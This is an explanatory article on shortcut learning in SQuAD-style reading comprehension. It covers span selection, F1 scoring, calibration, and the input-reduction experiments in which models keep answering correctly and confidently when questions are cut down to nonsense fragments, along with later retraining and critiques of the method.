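# Shortcut learning in SQuAD-style question answering: correct answers to questions reduced to nonsense

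## How SQuAD-style question answering works and what the model's confidence means

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reach right answers through features that merely occur alongside those answers in its training data. Researchers have studied it for years in reading comprehension, where a model receives a passage and a question about it. Much of that work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from SQuAD questions one at a time and found that a model often kept its correct answer, at nearly the same confidence, when only one or two words remained. Interpreting that result requires knowing how the dataset was made, how a model chooses an answer and what its confidence measures.

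### The dataset

SQuAD tests extractive question answering, in which the model answers by selecting a span, or stretch of words, from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues made the first version at Stanford and described it in *SQuAD* (2016). They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs and discarded the short ones. Then they paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. Later work mostly uses version 1.1, on which scores are about the same.

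The workers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them. They had instructions to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. This had some effect, since every question in the 192 examples that the researchers checked by hand differed from the answer sentence in vocabulary or grammar. But only 13.6% of those examples required information from more than one sentence.

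In version 1.1 the answer is also always there. A model never has to decide whether the passage answers the question, only where.

### How a model picks a span

In a two-sentence passage from the dataset, John Jacob Astor IV invests 100,000 dollars in 1899 so that Nikola Tesla can develop and produce a new lighting system, but Tesla uses the money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and the correct answer is "Colorado Springs experiments". A careless reader might answer with the lighting system, which Astor meant the money for.

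Feng and colleagues put this question to the reading component of DrQA, a recurrent neural network (one that processes text word by word and carries information along) that Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, trained to find answers in Wikipedia paragraphs. The network turns each passage word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its surroundings. What goes into that vector includes a flag for whether the word also occurs in the question, and a softer measure of similarity, so that "car" can match "vehicle". A second network condenses the whole question into one vector, *q*. The model then compares *q* with the vector *p* of every passage word, once to estimate whether the answer starts there and once to estimate whether it ends there:

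$$P_{\text{start}}(i) \propto \exp(p_i W_s q), \qquad P_{\text{end}}(j) \propto \exp(p_j W_e q)$$

Here *W*ₛ and *W*ₑ are grids of numbers that the model learns in training, and the sign ∝ means that the model rescales the values so that each set adds up to 1 over the passage. The winning span is the one with the highest product of start and end probability, provided the end does not come before the start or more than 15 words after it. With invented numbers, the calculation for the Tesla question might look like this:

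| Candidate span | Start probability | End probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs experiments | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| his Colorado Springs experiments | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Colorado Springs | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.056 |
| new lighting system | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

Many later experiments replace DrQA with BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in *BERT* (2018). BERT is a transformer, a network that relates all the words of a text to one another at once. It learns first by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia, and then from examples of a particular task. On SQuAD, it adds a start score and an end score for each span, which picks the same span as multiplying the start and end probabilities. Today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are far larger transformers trained to predict the next word of a text and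 then to follow instructions. They write an answer instead of selecting a span, so anyone who wants a confidence score has to calculate it from the probabilities of the written words or ask the model for a number.

### Scoring an answer

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the model's span is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's:

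$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the model returns "Colorado Springs" and the only reference answer is "Colorado Springs experiments". Exact match is 0, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. If the model had returned "his Colorado Springs experiments", exact match would still be 0, but precision would be 3/4, recall 1, and F1 about 0.86. When a question has several reference answers, the benchmark uses the one that gives the highest score. It reports averages over all questions on a scale of 100.

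People also score below 100. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowd worker's answers against other workers' answers, exact match was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8. Most mismatches involved inessential words at the edge of a span, and few were real disagreements about the answer.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which is 0.72 in the invented table. Feng and colleagues report a confidence of 0.78 for the real Tesla question and 0.91 when the question is reduced to the word "did". Some of their other SQuAD results give the start and end probabilities separately.

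The start probabilities add up to 1 over the passage whatever the question is, and so do the end probabilities. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 therefore cannot assign any probability to the question making no sense. Its confidence falls only when the probability is spread over several spans, so a high confidence means only that one span scored well above the others in that passage.

Whether such numbers deserve trust is a matter of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with *Ŷ* for the model's answer, *Y* for the true one and *P̂* for the confidence, perfect calibration means

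$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Say a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If it gets 48 of the 60 right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.8, so it is overconfident by 0.1. If it gets 24 of the 40 right, the second bin is exactly calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the questions, which here is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

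Guo and colleagues found that the accurate image and text classifiers of their day were generally overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade or more earlier. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Calibration describes a collection of answers to a particular kind of input. The probability in the formula is taken over the inputs the model is expected to receive, which for a SQuAD model are complete questions written by crowd workers. A model can be well calibrated on these questions and still have a confidence of 0.9 on gibberish, because the formula does not constrain confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

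### Right answers reached another way

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In one small example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned only where the shapes were, not what they looked like.

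Location was a spurious cue here, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but doesn't determine it. The shortcut was the rule the network based on location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Rules based on shape, pixel count and location all score well on pictures laid out like the training set, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no amount of testing on such pictures can tell them apart.

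*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for the correlation in the data itself, which is closer to what "spurious cue" means here. Its SQuAD example is a paragraph on geology with a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed" and says this may help distinguish a normal fault from a thrust fault. The question begins "Finding what" and continues in almost the same words. A program that looked up "Finding" in the paragraph and returned the next noun phrase would get full marks without understanding anything about faults.

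A crude rule can also answer the Tesla question. A reader who understands the question notices the word "spend", sees that Tesla departed from Astor's plan, and rules out the lighting system. A rule that always returns the last noun phrase of the passage gives the same span and the same exact match of 1. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two either, because a model whose crude rule works on nine questions in ten, and which reports 0.9 each time, is perfectly calibrated. Telling them apart requires a question on which they give different answers, such as what Astor meant his money to pay for, which the last-noun-phrase rule gets wrong. But SQuAD's test questions come from the same procedure as its training questions, so a cue that works in training will usually work in the test as well.

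Two results suggest how much a model can achieve by matching words. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model on features such as word overlap and grammatical links between words. It found the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time but was much worse at finding the exact span. Chen and colleagues report that removing both the exact-match flag and the softer similarity measure from DrQA cut its F1 from 78.8 to 59.4, while removing either one alone lowered it by only 1.5 points.

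None of this proves that a model takes shortcuts. People also look for the sentence that shares words with the question, and that sentence is often relevant because it shares them. Geirhos and colleagues argue only that a high score on a dataset is not by itself evidence of the ability that the dataset's name suggests. They do not deny that networks can acquire real abilities, and they concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

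### Questions without answers, and the human baseline

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, traced part of the problem to the guarantee that every question has an answer in the passage. This guarantee lets a model choose the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. To address this, they created SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that their passages do not answer. Crowd workers wrote these questions to look like the answerable ones and made sure that each passage contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but also names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a model could wrongly choose.

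The right response to such a question is to abstain, which scores 1 on both measures, while any span scores 0. The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimate the probability that a question has no answer and abstain when it passes a threshold. BERT abstains by selecting a special marker in front of the text instead of words in the passage. Both methods let a model decline a question that has lost its meaning, which a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot do.

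The new questions were hard at first. The best system in the 2018 paper scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 but only 66.3 on version 2.0. Always abstaining would have scored 48.9 on version 2.0, and crowd workers scored 89.5. The workers' answers were an imperfect standard, since 7 of the 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the researchers checked did have an answer.

Models have since passed the human baseline on both versions. On SQuAD 1.1, a combination of several BERT models had reached an F1 of 93.2 by December 2018, compared with 91.2 for humans. BERT still trailed humans on version 2.0 that year, at 83.1, but by June 2021 the top entry on Stanford's leaderboard had reached 93.2, compared with 89.5 for humans. The human figure on version 2.0 comes from crowd workers who had about a minute per question, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote. A model that beats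 this figure matches the reference answers more closely than those workers did, but its score doesn't show how it chose its answers.

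## Deleting question words until only nonsense is left

A common way to study how a model chose its answer is to remove one word from the input and measure how far the model's confidence drops. Doing this for every word gives a heatmap in which the most important words have the strongest colour. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words that seemed unimportant. If importance scores pick out what a model relies on, the remaining words should be ones that a person would need too.

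### Scoring the words

Let **x** be a question made up of the words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, let *y* be the model's answer to it, and let *f*(*y* | **x**) be the model's confidence in that answer. The importance of a word is the confidence with the word minus the confidence without it:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

Here **x**₋ᵢ is the question with its *i*-th word removed. As an invented example, suppose a model answers the full Tesla question with a confidence of 0.80. If its confidence falls to 0.55 without "spend", that word has an importance of 0.25. If its confidence rises to 0.84 without "What", that word has an importance of −0.04. The answer *y* is always the model's own, so the calculation doesn't use the reference answer.

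Scoring a question of *n* words this way takes *n* extra runs of the model, and the scores need recalculating after every deletion. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation. The network starts from a vector for each word, its embedding *v*ᵢ, and the gradient of the confidence with respect to *v*ᵢ measures how quickly the confidence would change if the embedding changed slightly. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives an estimate of the importance:

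$$g(x_i) \approx v_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(y \mid \mathbf{x})}{\partial v_i}$$

Removing a word is roughly like shrinking its embedding to zero. If the confidence changed linearly as the embedding shrank, the total change would equal the slope times the distance, which is what the formula calculates. One forward and one backward pass through the network then score every word at once. The estimate could be wrong because neural networks are not linear, but Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as trying every deletion.

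### The deletion loop

Input reduction repeats this scoring until the answer changes:

1. Run the model on the full question and record its answer.
2. Score every remaining word and delete the one with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same, return to step 2. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

For SQuAD, "the same" means exactly the same span. If the model switched from "Colorado Springs experiments" to "his Colorado Springs experiments", the deletion would not count, even though most readers would consider the answers equivalent.

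The loop never deletes words from the passage. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) explain in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that the passage supplies the possible answers as well as the evidence, so deleting its words takes options away from the model. If someone deleted everything in the passage except "Colorado Springs experiments", the model would have to return those words whatever the question was.

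Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end, where a different choice a few steps earlier would have allowed a shorter question. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions of a question side by side. It may delete any of the *k* least important words at each step, with *k* normally set to five. For a question that currently has *L* tokens (words and punctuation marks), the width is

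$$\max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

The search uses its full width of five for questions of eight or more tokens, a width of three for questions of six tokens, and a width of one for questions of four or fewer. Wider searches gave comparable results and took longer. The search often found several equally short versions of the same question.

The beam search looked for the shortest possible reduced questions, because these might also be the most meaningless. The examples that follow therefore come from a procedure designed to produce extreme cases.

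### The Tesla and Broncos questions

The loop reduces the Tesla question to "did". DrQA's confidence in the right answer rises from 0.78 on the full question to 0.91 on the reduced one.

The word "did" gives no reason to choose the experiments over the lighting system or the 100,000 dollars. DrQA's flag for words shared with the question is off for every word in the passage, because "did" doesn't occur there. The experiment doesn't establish that "did" triggers the answer, since the model might return the same span for almost any short question about this passage. Input reduction identifies words that can be removed without changing the answer, but it doesn't identify the cue that the model used, which could lie in the leftover words, the passage or a combination of the two.

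A second example shows the loop one deletion at a time. In the passage, two American football teams prepare for the Super Bowl, the Panthers at a San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is about the Broncos, and the model answers "Stanford University" at every step. The last column below is the product of the start and end probabilities that Feng and colleagues report.

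| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
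| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable because the passage gives a practice site for each team and a reader can no longer tell which team is meant. The next four deletions only make the English worse. Yet the gradient estimate ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, and the model became very slightly more confident without it.

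Removing "Where", the word that asks for a place, lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.20, but the loop accepts the deletion because Stanford University is still the highest-scoring span. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout, which is true of every line except the last. The model's confidence evidently could fall when a word was removed, but it did not fall when the team's name was removed, even though the name determines which place is correct. Feng and colleagues do not report what the model answered when asked about the Panthers, which would have shown whether the team's name ever made a difference.

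Deleting words also reduced the SQuAD questions "Where was the Central Secretariat based?" to "the based" and "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" to "Where". "Where" still indicates that the answer is a place, but the passage mentions Houston, Rice University, Cape Canaveral and the Langley Research Center, so a person would have to choose among them.

### How short and how confident

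Across the SQuAD validation set, the average question shrank from 11.5 words to 2.27, and many questions shrank to one word. The model's start and end probabilities were only slightly lower on the reduced questions than on the full ones. Longpre and colleagues obtained similarly short questions from two large transformers, BERT and XLNet, so the result was not specific to DrQA.

The loop keeps a deletion only if the model's answer stays the same, so accuracy on the reduced questions must equal accuracy on the full ones. Longpre and colleagues report that a BERT model scored an F1 of 87.74 on both full and reduced SQuAD questions, a match that the procedure guarantees. The informative results are how short the questions become and how confident the model remains.

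Even the model's confidence is partly a product of the method, because the loop selects the deletions that reduce it least. But the loop does not require confidence to stay high, as the last line of the Broncos table shows. If the model's confidence had fallen steadily as the questions lost their meaning, the result would have been very different.

The search also has many chances to succeed. A question of 11 words contains 11 one-word fragments and 55 two-word fragments. Suppose that each word on its own had a one-in-five chance of producing the original answer, and that these chances were independent. The probability that at least one of the 11 words would work is then

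$$1 - 0.8^{11} \approx 0.91$$

Fragments of a question are not independent, and the beam search doesn't try all of them. Still, the search is much more likely to find one fragment that works than a randomly chosen fragment is to work. Longpre and colleagues measured the difference by deleting words at random until each question was as short as its reduced version. Their BERT model's F1 on these random fragments was 26.42. The model could not answer from just any two words of a question, and the 2018 result does not show that DrQA could.

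Deleting words by a fixed rule avoids this kind of selection. In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) removed every noun and verb from a set of arithmetic problems, leaving the numbers and other words. The accuracy of a small recurrent network fell from about 86% to 55%. It still solved more than half of the problems, even though they no longer described any events. More recently, *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) applied rules based on parts of speech to questions given to language models.

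Input reduction had similar effects outside SQuAD. In textual entailment, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, Feng and colleagues cut the second sentence from 7.5 words to 1.5 on average. They also cut questions about pictures from 6.2 words to 2.3. Newcomb and Kalita could delete an average of 62.3% of the words in a maths problem before the network's answer became wrong, although they caution that the network was very confident on almost every input, including those it got wrong.

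### Testing the reduced questions on people

A short question can still be meaningful. "Where" could be enough if the passage named only one place, so Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still answer the shortened questions.

For each of the three tasks, the researchers sampled 200 examples the model had answered correctly and reduced each one. They recruited two groups of crowd workers per task. One group saw the original inputs and the other saw the reduced ones, along with the unchanged passage, first sentence or picture. Because the groups were separate, nobody could answer a reduced question by remembering the full one.

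In another test, workers saw the original example with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random. They said which shortened version they preferred. If input reduction kept the words that carry the meaning, workers should have preferred its version most of the time.

The table gives F1 for SQuAD and percentages for everything else. It separates the entailment examples by their correct label.

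| Task | People's score, full | People's score, reduced | Preferred reduced over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| Entailment: follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| Entailment: neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| Entailment: contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| Questions about pictures | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

On SQuAD, people's F1 score fell by almost 49 points when they were given the reduced questions, while the model answered all of the same questions correctly. The human score did not fall to zero, presumably because the passage limits the plausible answers and F1 gives credit for partial matches. Workers' preferences split almost evenly between questions reduced to the words that preserved the model's answer and questions reduced at random.

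The evidence is less uniform on the other tasks, and "nonsense" describes some of their reduced inputs less well than it describes SQuAD's. People did nearly as well on reduced "neither" examples as on full ones, though they already scored low on the full ones. They still recognised 60.6% of the reduced contradictions, well above the third expected from random guessing among three labels. One of these paired a man adjusting dials with the single word "sleeping", which is enough for a sensible guess. With pictures, the workers showed a modest preference for the reduced questions.

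DrQA also had preparation that the people in the study did not. It had trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD questions and could have learned what crowd workers tend to ask about a paragraph. The people's low scores show that the reduced questions do not convey the original meaning to an ordinary reader, but the questions may still contain a statistical clue that someone with enough exposure to the dataset could learn to use. Feng and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to overconfidence and retrained the models to be less certain on reduced inputs.

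*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) soon included input reduction in a public toolkit that developers could use to inspect their own models. The paper classes the method as an adversarial attack, a way of exposing a model's weaknesses with altered inputs, because the reduced inputs are usually nonsensical and yet receive confident answers. But input reduction can sometimes produce an intelligible explanation. In the paper's own example, a model that labels names in a sentence still recognised a location when the only words left were "in downtown", which resembles a rule that a person might write down.

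### Why heatmaps did not reveal the problem

Heatmaps based on the same importance scores had generally highlighted the words that a reader would expect. They gave little sign that a model might keep its answer if those words were removed.

In the Broncos example, the heatmap would have left "Broncos" uncoloured in the full question, and an attentive reader could have noticed that the model was neglecting the team's name. Feng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the model, not of the heatmap. But a heatmap compares the full question only with versions that lack one word, so the original heatmap doesn't show strange behaviour that starts after several deletions.

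Another of their examples shows how quickly a word's importance can change as other words are deleted. The passage is about Death Wish Coffee, which won a free television commercial in a contest run by the software brand QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The loop first deletes "contest". "Advertisement" is then the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least, so the loop deletes "QuickBooks" next. That makes "advertisement" the least important word, and the loop deletes it too. It continues until only "What" is left.

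A word can fall from first to last because its importance depends on the words around it. Invented confidences for this question illustrate how:

| Which of the two words the question contains | Confidence |
|---|---|
| "QuickBooks" and "advertisement" | 0.90 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.50 |
| "advertisement" only | 0.89 |
| neither | 0.88 |

With both words present, "advertisement" has an importance of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and "QuickBooks" has an importance of 0.01, so deleting "QuickBooks" looks harmless. But once it is deleted, the importance of "advertisement" drops to 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. A drop like this could happen if "QuickBooks" made the model favour the wrong company whenever "advertisement" was missing. Feng and colleagues did not trace the cause in the real example.

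They call a change in the model's output first-order sensitivity, and a change in the importance scores second-order sensitivity. For two words *i* and *j*, the amount by which deleting *j* lowers the importance of *i* is

$$\bigl[f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-j}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i,-j})\bigr]$$

In the invented example, this comes to 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, even though deleting "QuickBooks" changed the confidence by only 0.01. If a model gave each word a fixed weight and added up the weights, the expression would always be zero, and a heatmap would remain valid after any number of deletions. Recurrent networks and transformers combine words in more complicated ways, but a heatmap can lead readers to think these models calculate a weighted sum.

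Repetition can also hide a word's importance. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), three members of the same team, give the example of a film review that expresses approval in four different ways. Removing one barely changes the model's prediction while the other three remain, so no single word may look important, even though the prediction depends on all four together. Input reduction can avoid this problem because it deletes the repetitions one by one until the prediction depends on the last one alone.

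Their main objection to heatmaps is that the scores are calculated from the model's confidence, which can be unreliable. If a model stays confident when it loses information it needs, subtracting one confidence from another will make that information look unimportant. They tried replacing confidence with a measure of how many similar training examples supported the model's prediction. On film reviews averaging about 20 words, this measure highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 for ordinary deletion scores, and it less often picked out words that seemed irrelevant to a human reader. In repetitive reviews, it sometimes found no important words.

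Any score based on deletion has another problem. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a text with missing words is usually unlike anything in the training data. The model's response can therefore depend on its random starting weights or its designer's choices, as well as on what it learned. The paper's example is an imagined BERT model that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. If an experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker, every comparison uses the model's response to a lone marker, which it was never trained to interpret.

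Hase and colleagues accept that the deletion caused the change in a particular trained model's confidence, but they object to treating the score as evidence of what the model learned from its data, since part of it may have another source. The problem is especially serious for input reduction, because each deletion moves the question further from normal ones. That copy of DrQA did have 0.91 confidence in its answer when the question was just "did", but it had not been trained on any SQuAD question consisting of that word alone. To address the problem, Hase and colleagues trained models on both complete texts and randomly shortened ones, keeping the original labels. The models became more robust to missing words, but their accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

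## First explanation: the model was never trained to be unsure

Feng and colleagues attribute the confident answers to the way neural networks learn. The SQuAD 1.1 training set contains tens of thousands of sensible questions, each with a correct span, and no questions for which a model should spread its probability over the whole passage. On this view, DrQA's confidence of 0.91 on "did" is what the network happens to produce for an input that its training never covered.

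### What maximum likelihood rewards

DrQA and BERT learn by maximum likelihood: training adjusts the network to make the correct answers in the data as probable as possible. If the correct span starts at word *s* and ends at word *e*, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log P_{\text{start}}(s) - \log P_{\text{end}}(e)$$

With both probabilities at 0.9 the loss is 0.21, and with both at 0.99 it is 0.02, so training keeps raising the model's confidence even on questions it already answers correctly. Confident mistakes add much more to the loss, which is 9.2 if both probabilities are 0.01. This should keep confidence in line with accuracy, since the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. But as Guo and colleagues explain, a large network can get nearly all its training examples right, which leaves few mistakes to limit its confidence. In one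 of their image classifiers, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the loss on those images got worse, because the network's probabilities had become less reliable.

The total loss is a sum over the training questions, and "did" is not one of them. Training changes the model's confidence on "did" only as a side effect of improving its answers to real questions.

Overconfidence could therefore come from overfitting to real questions or from never training on meaningless ones. Feng and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation by running input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data. Early and late copies gave similar results, which is evidence against overfitting. The lack of training on meaningless questions remains a possible cause because it is present from the first pass.

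Longpre and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Earlier research had found that large pretrained transformers are better calibrated than older networks, even on text from unfamiliar sources. If poor calibration were the cause, BERT should need longer questions than DrQA and be less confident on the reduced ones. Yet BERT's reduced SQuAD questions were about as short as DrQA's, and in 85% of cases it was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one. This is good evidence against poor calibration in general as the cause, although the earlier research measured calibration on real sentences, not fragments.

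Benchmarks other than SQuAD also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential benchmarks for language models and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had learned only to predict text, including GPT-2, an English model from 2019. None used phrases such as "not sure" significantly more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones.

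### Confident answers to noise

Researchers had already seen similar behaviour in image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) discusses "rubbish class examples", inputs that a person would not put in any of the available categories. The researchers gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. It assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for unrecognisable images that would get a particular label. Networks labelled some of these images with 99.99% confidence.

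The output format was part of the problem. The digit network's ten probabilities had to add up to 1, as DrQA's start probabilities do. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each digit its own yes-or-no probability, so that the network could reject all ten, the error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%, which is still high.

They attributed the rest to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In a linear model, moving an input further from the training data in the same direction makes the scores more extreme. In a two-way choice, a category that leads by 2 points has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the input doubles the lead to 4 points and raises the probability to 0.98, although the input may now resemble nothing the model has seen. A different type of network, whose response fades with distance from familiar examples, made no errors on the noise.

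Feng and colleagues cite this account, but it has since lost support as an explanation of adversarial examples, which are normal inputs with small changes that cause mistakes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to such examples. The explanation of overconfidence still holds without linearity, as long as training on real inputs leaves the response to meaningless ones unconstrained.

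A reduced question differs from random noise in two ways. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from a real question, while random noise is far from any real image. The model also still gives the answer that was correct for the full question, whereas noise has no correct label. Overconfidence can explain why the winning span has a high probability, but not why it is the right one. Something in the passage or the remaining words must lead the model to that span.

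### Why rescaling the confidence doesn't help

If the model is overconfident, the obvious remedy is to turn its confidence down. The standard way to do this is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes as the simplest and most effective correction after training. A network first gives each possible answer *k* a score *z*ₖ and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T* before the conversion:

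$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Developers choose the value that gives the best probabilities on held-out examples. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. On one image classifier, adjusting *T* alone cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling doesn't help with the Tesla question. Suppose for simplicity that the model chooses between only two spans and that *T* is 2, which takes the square root of the odds. The confidence on the full question falls from 0.78 to 0.65, and the confidence on "did" falls from 0.91 to 0.76, so the model is still more confident about the nonsense. A larger *T* would lower the confidence on "did" further, but it would also make the model underconfident on real questions.

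Feng and colleagues make the general point that temperature scaling adjusts the overall distribution of confidences and doesn't correct the confidence for particular inputs. The method also assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will later receive, and for SQuAD those examples are complete questions. Rescaling adds no information about the input, but products can obscure this. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text, and found that the separate "confidence" score returned with each answer was a fixed rescaling of the top probability.

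### Retraining on the reduced questions

Feng and colleagues instead gave the model examples on which it should be unsure. They ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the shortest versions of every question, and continued training DrQA to maximise

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x},\,y)} \log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\bigr)$$

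The first sum is the usual log-likelihood of the correct answers to real questions **x**. The second is the entropy ℍ of the model's predictions on the reduced questions **x̃**. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. For a choice among 100 words, it is 0 if one word has all the probability and about 4.6, its maximum, if each word has 0.01. The weight of the second sum, λ, was 0.001 for SQuAD. The researchers alternated between two batches of real questions and two batches of reduced ones.

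They then ran input reduction again on the retrained model and repeated the tests with crowd workers.

| SQuAD result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Average length of reduced questions, in words | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| People's F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| People preferring the reduced question to a random one of equal length | 53.70% | 62.75% |

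After retraining, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Another question asks whom the Broncos beat in the AFC Championship game, and its passage also mentions their win over a different team in an earlier round. Before retraining, this question shrank to "Who the defeat the", and afterwards to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a person can answer.

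Longer fragments are easier to understand, so people's F1 rose partly because the fragments were longer. The preference test controls for length by comparing fragments with the same number of words. The gains were smaller on the other tasks. Reduced entailment sentences grew only from 1.50 to 2.20 words, and people did slightly worse than before on the "neither" examples.

A control experiment showed that the choice of fragments matters. When Feng and colleagues retrained models on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths, the reduced inputs did not get longer and accuracy on full inputs did not improve. Random fragments probably contain few of the word combinations that make a model confident, so the penalty has little to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar with images. A network they trained to make no errors on random noise still failed when they adjusted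 the noise slightly to raise the probability of a chosen label.

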